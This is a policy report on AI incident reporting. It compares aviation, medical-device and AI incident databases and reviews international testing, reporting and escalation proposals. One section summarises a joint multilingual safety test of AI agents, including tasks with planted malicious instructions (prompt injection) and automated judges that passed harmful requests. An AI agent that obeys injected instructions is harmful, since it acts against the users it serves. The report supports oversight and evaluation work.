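NASA's aviation safety reporting system now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has sent about 8,150 alerts to organizations that could fix a problem. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit and to the development of collision-warning equipment. NASA is describing its own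 programme, and it accepts that nobody can count the accidents that reports prevented.

The model doesn't work everywhere. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

Even a large number of reports may not lead to fixes. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Investigators later found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or almost 13 a day. FlightGlobal reported that the data came from a voluntary safety reporting system that the FAA could have used at any time. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA did not analyse such data well enough or act in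 time.

The FAA missed the pattern because it had mostly checked the events one by one for rule violations, according to Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Some staff feared retaliation, and managers often discouraged reports that made their facility look bad. A health ministry could miss a pattern in the same way if it closed each chatbot case separately without counting how many involved the same product.

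Aviation records have gaps too. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) cites a finding that only 57% of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published final report. It also cites interviews in which pilots working in Greece said fear of blame kept them from reporting incidents.

### AI in medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration requires manufacturers of medical devices to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 such reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, or little more than one per device on average. Nobody knows how often people used the devices, so it is impossible to say how much of the low number is due to safety and how much to under-reporting.

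Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Their manufacturers may have been more diligent about reporting. Babic and colleagues write that over 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, but the top four product types in their table account for 82%.

The reports contain little that would help an investigator. All omit the location of the event, 32% omit the date, and 73% omit whether the reporter was a health professional. Location matters because an AI system may work well on one hospital's patients and badly on another's. Two reports were filed as deaths, but neither reporter believed the device was responsible.

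The categories also fit AI poorly. Manufacturers must classify each report as a malfunction, an injury or a death. A program that gradually gets worse at diagnosing one ethnic group hasn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, so its manufacturer may not realise there is anything to report.

Some devices do get fixed. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which manufacturers or regulators had recalled 43 of 903 authorised AI devices (4.8%). Another study found links between reports of harm, recalls and software defects in AI for radiology. But these figures don't show how many recalls began with a report. Near misses rarely seem to reach the database. In a set of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm and only 4% described near misses.

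Australia decided that voluntary reports from hospitals were not enough and made reporting mandatory from 21 March 2026, after its medicines and devices regulator, the TGA, gave hospitals a year to practise. The duty covers deaths and serious deterioration in a patient's health involving high-risk devices, but not events at general practices or residential aged care homes, according to *New mandatory medical device reporting* (Williams, McKie and Cass, 2026). BioWorld reported that nearly three-quarters of those consulted supported mandatory reporting, though many worried about duplicate and unreliable data. A hospital in Melbourne would have to report the triage chatbot's error only if the chatbot counted as a high-risk medical device.

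### What each choice costs

A legal duty brings in reports that companies would rather not send. Wei and Heim cite a study of American laws that made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints about identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, perhaps because companies took more care. But a company may report only what the law requires. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also stolen the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

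Hiding the reporter's name makes people less afraid of losing their job or reputation, but if nobody knows who sent a report, nobody can ask which version of the chatbot was running. The maker of the glucose monitor could contact a user and still had this problem, because the user refused to help it find the fault. NASA compromises by having an analyst read the full report and remove anything that identifies the reporter before others can see it.

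A broad trigger catches near misses, but it can also produce more reports than staff can read. In one hospital study, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, if the invented country had 50 harmful AI incidents a year, it would also have 15,000 near misses. Reading a report on each would take 7,500 hours at half an hour per report, more than four people's work for a year. The ministry could require a quick report only for serious incidents, accept short voluntary reports on near misses, and use software to group similar ones.

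Protection from penalties encourages people to report but can leave victims without evidence. In a survey of health care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports couldn't be used in lawsuits. A compromise suggested for India and Australia would protect only the report itself.

A government could also have a regulator receive the mandatory reports and a body that cannot fine anyone receive the voluntary ones. Many AI safety institutes would suit the second role if companies trusted them not to pass names to the regulator.

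### What the AI Incident Database shows

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, with aviation as his model. But its editors have no power to investigate and rely mostly on press reports, which seldom explain why a system failed.

The database contains little evidence of companies saying publicly what they have learned from incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports. Since 2023 the editors have tagged responses from the organisations involved, and 48 incidents had at least one tag. The researchers found that only five of the 163 tagged reports were official responses that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The rest were mostly reactions from other people or comments that journalists and regulators had obtained. In those five, the companies promised to learn but didn't say what they would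 do differently.

Companies may have made changes without announcing them, but another developer could learn very little from the responses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as still at an early stage. Researchers have tried using language models to infer possible causes from incident reports, but a model cannot recover the contents of unpublished logs.

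Richards and colleagues found that the reports came almost entirely from English-language media, and that a few people had submitted hundreds of them. A handful of editors can therefore make one subject look common by searching for it. Editors who search more widely will still miss incidents that nobody has published.

Other studies have the same problem. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, drawn from three public collections, including this database and the OECD's. It has no breakdown by country, and none of the accounts comes directly from a child. It also says that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, are likely to be under-counted because they seldom produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, warns that large English-speaking companies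 are over-represented.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest attempt to measure what the databases miss. It estimates how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users raised the subject. The estimate combines the number of users with OpenAI's figures on how many discuss suicide in a given week and how often its models respond badly.

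| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

By this estimate, the number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, while the chance of getting one fell by almost half. Someone who looked only at the database would conclude that the problem had grown sixfold. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI measured bad responses on difficult test conversations, so the rate in ordinary ones was probably lower, and because other companies' chatbots may behave differently. The gap between 12 entries and 4 million conversations is not a rate of under-reporting, because a bad response does not necessarily cause an injury.

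Mengesha and colleagues recommend using surveys and data from the companies rather than individual reports to track harm this private and widespread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that under-reporting may also get worse as AI becomes routine and journalists lose interest in ordinary failures.

### Where should a government start?

McGregor writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, published on 23 June 2026, that companies and governments have not built and shared their own collections in the way he had hoped. Companies know most about their own failures, but a candid record of harm would also be useful to an opposing lawyer. Many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents.

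He advises governments to start with AI security incidents. Officials already know how to collect and share information about software flaws, and companies generally accept that this helps them. Collecting evidence of harm is harder politically because it could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Governments could extend the system to other AI failures once they had the staff and experience.

This advice is realistic, but its main weakness is visible in China and India, where cyber rules usually don't cover AI errors that involve no attacker. A government that stopped after the first step would never hear about the hospital's chatbot. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes starting instead with the duties that Indian telecom companies already have, and a health regulator could do the same for hospitals.

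*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a wider scheme with three routes. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, while staff and other organisations could report the rest voluntarily. The public, journalists and watchdog groups would have a simple route of their own. In the chatbot case, the hospital would have to report the heart attack, a nurse could report an earlier near miss, and the patient could send in the words she had typed.

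They argue that each reporting route misses something on its own. In American health care, voluntary reporting left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. Under the hybrid scheme, the government would set minimum requirements that each sector could adapt. An independent agency would investigate major incidents and recommend changes, as crash investigators do in transport.

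CSET, a research center at Georgetown, wrote the proposal for the United States, where scattered reporting rules are already a problem. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cyber reporting requirements across 22 federal agencies. A smaller country could avoid much of this problem by using one form for all three reporting routes. The investigation agency would be the expensive part, and a country with few AI specialists might have to start with a small team inside an existing safety body.

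### The objection about lawsuits

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, warns that broad reporting rules could burden companies, lead to lawsuits and produce little useful information. He would prefer a system limited to critical incidents involving specific capabilities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

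Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society, a nonprofit that wants a national database, replies that a well-designed system would reduce the legal risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably. If it reported incidents, learned from other companies' reports and improved its product, it would have a written record to use as evidence.

This reply is convincing for a company that fixes its faults, but much weaker for one that reports a dangerous error and leaves the product unchanged, because the report then proves that the company knew. Many victims would welcome that proof, but it gives a careless company a reason to stay silent or write less down. Voluntary reporting therefore probably needs legal protection as well as Jeanmaire's argument.

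The medical device reports support Thierer's worry about useless information, since the location was blank in every one even though they were filed under a legal duty. A few compulsory fields, such as the product's version and the place where it failed, would help more than a longer list of reportable events. The two sides also disagree less about scope than it first appears. Jeanmaire would make reporting mandatory only for grave events, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and would leave near misses to a voluntary channel.

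## How do countries share guidance, tests and incident reports?

Countries share guidance widely and have tested some models together, but they share incident reports much less. No worldwide channel for AI incidents appears to exist, and a government can't learn of a failure abroad through its national reporting system unless someone in the other country passes the report on.

| Group or agreement | Main product | US | China |
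|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and advice for evaluators | Member | Not a member |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | Code of conduct and company reports | Member | Not a member |
| ASEAN | Regional guides, planned safety network | Not a member | Not a member |
| African Union | Continental AI strategy | Not a member | Not a member |
| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | Researchers took part | Researchers took part |
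| Manchester Compact | Proposed G20 agreement | In the G20, not committed | In the G20, not committed |

### The network of institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members dropped "safety" from the network's name in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. They now focus on how to measure what AI models can do.

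The network completed its first guidance document in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that are scored by software. It advises them to define in advance what they want to measure, consider whether a model has seen the questions in training, and compare the software's scores with human scores on a sample. They should score every model's answers by the same rules, but may adapt the prompts to each model if they want to measure the most it can do.

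The document doesn't cover AI agents, red-teaming or the interpretation of results. A health ministry that followed it could get a reliable score for a model and still not know whether the score was high enough for hospital use. Members plan to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### A joint test of AI agents

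The network has published three joint tests. The third, from July 2025, examined AI agents, and every member except the US took part. The UK led the work on cybersecurity, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes that work in detail.

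The team prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, and most of the others came from public tests. The agents used simulated tools, so they couldn't send real emails or move real money. There were three kinds of task:

- A harmful request, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
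- An ordinary request that led the agent to a file or web page with a malicious instruction inside, like the plumber's invoice. The agent passed if the instruction failed to influence it.
- An ordinary request with a danger the user had missed, such as posting several messages when one contained a password. The agent passed if it finished the job without doing harm or asked the user what to do.

The agents were two unnamed models, a larger closed one (model A) and a smaller one with downloadable weights (model B). People fluent in each language marked the results. Two other models also marked them so that the team could see how far software can replace human judges.

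Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average (33% to 57%, depending on the language), and Model B passed 23% (14% to 35%). In the network's previous test, which used ordinary conversations, some pass rates reached about 99%. The models and tasks differed, but the gap suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots.

The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, so a low score doesn't always mean an agent was dangerous. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or, in some tasks, couldn't get a tool to work. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks.

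Small differences between languages mean little, because each model attempted each task only once. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a score of 46% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Model A did better in English than in other languages overall, but model B did not.

The results for the software judges are more useful to a government that wants to automate its testing. The better judge disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. When the judges disagreed with people, the software was usually too lenient. In one case, the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

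### How the countries' methods differed

France objected to having the judges identify the type of task, since the testers already knew it. French researchers removed that step from the judges' instructions, added a question about whether the tools had failed, and tried the new version on a different model. The added question would help to separate clumsy agents from unsafe ones.

South Korean researchers repeated the test five times at each of 11 settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Changing the temperature made no significant difference. They also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones were generally safer. However, one large model did worse on fraud than its smaller version, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

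The human judges also differed in how they handled unclear cases. Some still gave a pass or fail, while others were quicker to mark the case as impossible to assess. They did not always agree on whether an action was harmful, such as sending a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Translation added more noise. For example, if a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the simulated tool, the agent might search for somebody who didn't exist.

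Seah and colleagues regard these lessons about method as their main result, which is sensible because newer models have long since surpassed the ones they tested. The network's first test, in 2024, had a similar aim. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members used two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, partly to learn how to make their tools work together.

A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote tasks, translated them and marked answers, but there is no record that it ran a model. The same is true of Canada, so national wealth can't fully explain the difference. Public documents don't show whether the two countries chose this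 role.

If Kenya lacks the means to run such tests, it can't check the next model a Nairobi hospital wants to buy. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise. They also note that the automated judges did worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the tools. No Indian institute took part, although two of the nine languages were Indian.

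### What companies report to the G7

The G7 group of large democracies began its Hiroshima Process on AI in 2023 and agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework where organisations explain how they follow the code. Its questions fall into seven groups:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting systems
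- telling the public about models
- internal governance, including how the organisation handles incidents
- marking AI-generated content
- research on safety
- wider benefits to society

About 20 organisations answered in the first round, in spring 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies. No Chinese developer was among them. The OECD publishes the answers, so customers in countries with no AI law can read them before signing a contract.

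Every company gets the same questions, but the answers are hard to compare because most are descriptions in the company's own words. Nobody checks them against internal records. Two developers might both write that they have a process for handling incidents, even if one has a team on call all night and the other has only an email address. The reports would be much more useful if they included a few questions with numerical answers, such as how many hours the company takes to notify an affected customer.

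### Regional guides and shared research

ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics has seven principles and practical advice on subjects such as internal responsibility and how much to involve people in decisions made with AI. The nine subjects in a 2025 supplement on generative AI, which include incident reporting, closely follow Singapore's national framework. Both documents are voluntary. In October 2025, ASEAN leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. The network could test models in languages that larger institutes neglect. Even the agent test that Singapore led had no tasks in Thai, Vietnamese or Indonesian.

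The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Reducing risks is one of its aims, but it is mainly a plan for governments, and the union does not seem to have published a safety guide for developers or deployers. African testers may need lasting resources more than another guide. Adan and colleagues studied 12 projects that evaluated AI for African languages or settings, and all of them relied on temporary resources. No project had all three of the following: its own computers, a permanent team and funding for several years. Kenya's institute has a team and a mandate of several years, but the researchers found no dedicated computing power there.

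The Singapore Consensus is a list of AI safety research priorities that scientists from several countries, including the US and China, drew up in 2025. It covers how to build trustworthy systems, assess their risks and keep control of them after release, but it does not require any government or company to fund the research. It argues that even rivals gain from sharing some safety research, since neither wants an accident.

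### Why incident reports rarely cross borders

Officials can copy another country's guideline without asking permission. Incident reports are harder to share because, unlike guidelines, they may contain patients' names, trade secrets and software flaws that criminals could exploit. Fear of lawsuits and embarrassment also discourages sharing reports across borders, and neither China nor California publishes individual ones.

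Reporting thresholds also differ. A near miss that a Vietnamese hospital has to report may fall outside California's law, so an official in California would have no report to send to Vietnam, even if the same model had failed in both places. Shared fields like the OECD's make reports easier to compare, but only when both countries collect them.

The third obstacle is that nobody knows whom to contact. In Australia, OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal sat unread for more than a day. AI has no equivalent of two public health arrangements. Each country has a national contact point for the World Health Organization, and governments must always report certain diseases, such as smallpox and SARS, however mild the outbreak looks.

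### When should other countries get involved?

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide which incidents need an international response. The researchers narrowed 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other industries to eight. An official works through the eight in order to determine whether to escalate the incident to an international response, alert other countries or take no action.

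Suppose the triage chatbot missed the woman's heart attack 20 days after it mistook a stroke for a migraine in the neighbouring country.

| Criterion | Threshold | Chatbot case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | AI played a part in causing the event | Yes |
| 2. Scope | No field is excluded | In scope |
| 3. Immediate trigger | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights; or a developer that can't confirm it is able to correct or stop the system | No |
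| 4. Pattern | A related event within about 30 days for a shared technical cause, 60 for a similar use or 90 for similar behaviour in different models | Yes, so officials assess both cases together |
| 5a. Type of harm | Any of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss and privacy | Physical harm |
| 5b. Severity | Level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale | Probably level 4, so escalate |
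| 6. Spread | Harm in two countries, or harm still spreading across borders that needs action abroad or can't be undone | Not reached |
| 7. Permanent harm | Lasting damage with consequences for other countries | Not reached |
| 8. Near miss | Harm would have reached level 4 or 5, and other systems or countries could have the same fault | Not reached |

The process stops at criterion 5b because level 4 covers serious and potentially lasting harm to individuals. The woman's injury would probably qualify even without the case next door. Gomez and colleagues deliberately include some local events because investigators may need help from abroad. Here, the ministry might need logs from the American developer. But if every lasting injury involving AI led to an international response, officials would have too many cases to handle. They could keep automatic escalation for level 5 and require some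 foreign connection at level 4.

If a nurse had called an ambulance in time, criterion 8 would apply. The woman could have suffered severe harm and other hospitals use the same product, so her country would send an alert. An alert may be the most useful outcome for most health ministries because it lets them check their own chatbots without waiting for an international investigation.

The time limits look too short for rare medical errors. If the stroke case had happened 45 days before the woman's case instead of 20, it would have fallen outside the 30-day limit for a shared technical cause, and officials would have assessed her case alone. By comparison, EU financial rules group related computer failures over six months. Officials can also find a pattern only if the neighbouring country has shared its report, which it currently has no routine way to do.

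Criterion 3 is the proposal's main improvement on existing law. California's law treats the theft of a model's weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. By then, thieves could have copied the weights many times. Under the proposal, a government would escalate as soon as it learned of the theft. But the wording on loss of control needs revision, because a literal reader might escalate every incident involving a model with downloadable weights.

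Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. The mass of sexualised images from Grok qualified for escalation because of their combined harm, which a law applied to each event separately might not cover. The criteria exclude no field, yet the researchers discarded a case about military targeting as a test of scope, so the rules and the results don't fully match. The researchers acknowledge that other assessors might reach different decisions, and they want exercises with a wider range of participants.

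The proposal also does not specify which body would receive an escalated report. NAAIMES has the technical knowledge, but it has no emergency role and no Chinese member.

### Could the Manchester Compact bring in China and the US?

Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would have a wider membership, because the G20 includes both countries. According to 10 Downing Street, it has four parts: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good. Prime Minister Burnham told MPs that the experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

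The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Britain wants leaders to sign the compact at their Manchester summit, which the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026) dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. But Burnham has warned that waiting until then would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). In his outline, Burnham doesn't say who should receive incident reports or whether one government would have to pass them to another.

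China would probably sign a statement of principles. It signed the declarations at the AI summits in Britain in 2023 and France in 2025, and in September 2026 its foreign ministry called for global safeguards. But the Chinese government keeps incident reports secret, so sharing them or admitting foreign experts to Chinese laboratories would be a much bigger step.

The US is harder to predict. It signed the 2023 declaration, but both it and Britain refused to sign in 2025. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). American officials still take part in NAAIMES, and NIST (2026) said they would advocate there for both US interests and high-quality measurement. The White House also wants developers to disclose incidents to it immediately,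 so reporting may be easier to agree on than outside inspection.

Burnham admits that bringing the two countries together on supervising AI "feels challenging" (Hornung 2026, *Burnham*). A broad text that both could sign would probably contain few real duties, so a narrower agreement might achieve more. Each government could name an office that answers at any hour, and promise to warn another country when it learns that an AI agent from one of its developers has broken into that country's systems. Neither side would have to publish anything or let inspectors in.

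The US and the Soviet Union set a precedent for sharing incident reports during the Cold War, when both signed a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. But other countries can detect radiation that drifts across their borders, so a government gains little by hiding a large accident. By contrast, the victim of a break-in by an AI agent may never notice it, and a government that learns of one from a domestic developer could stay silent with much less risk of being caught.
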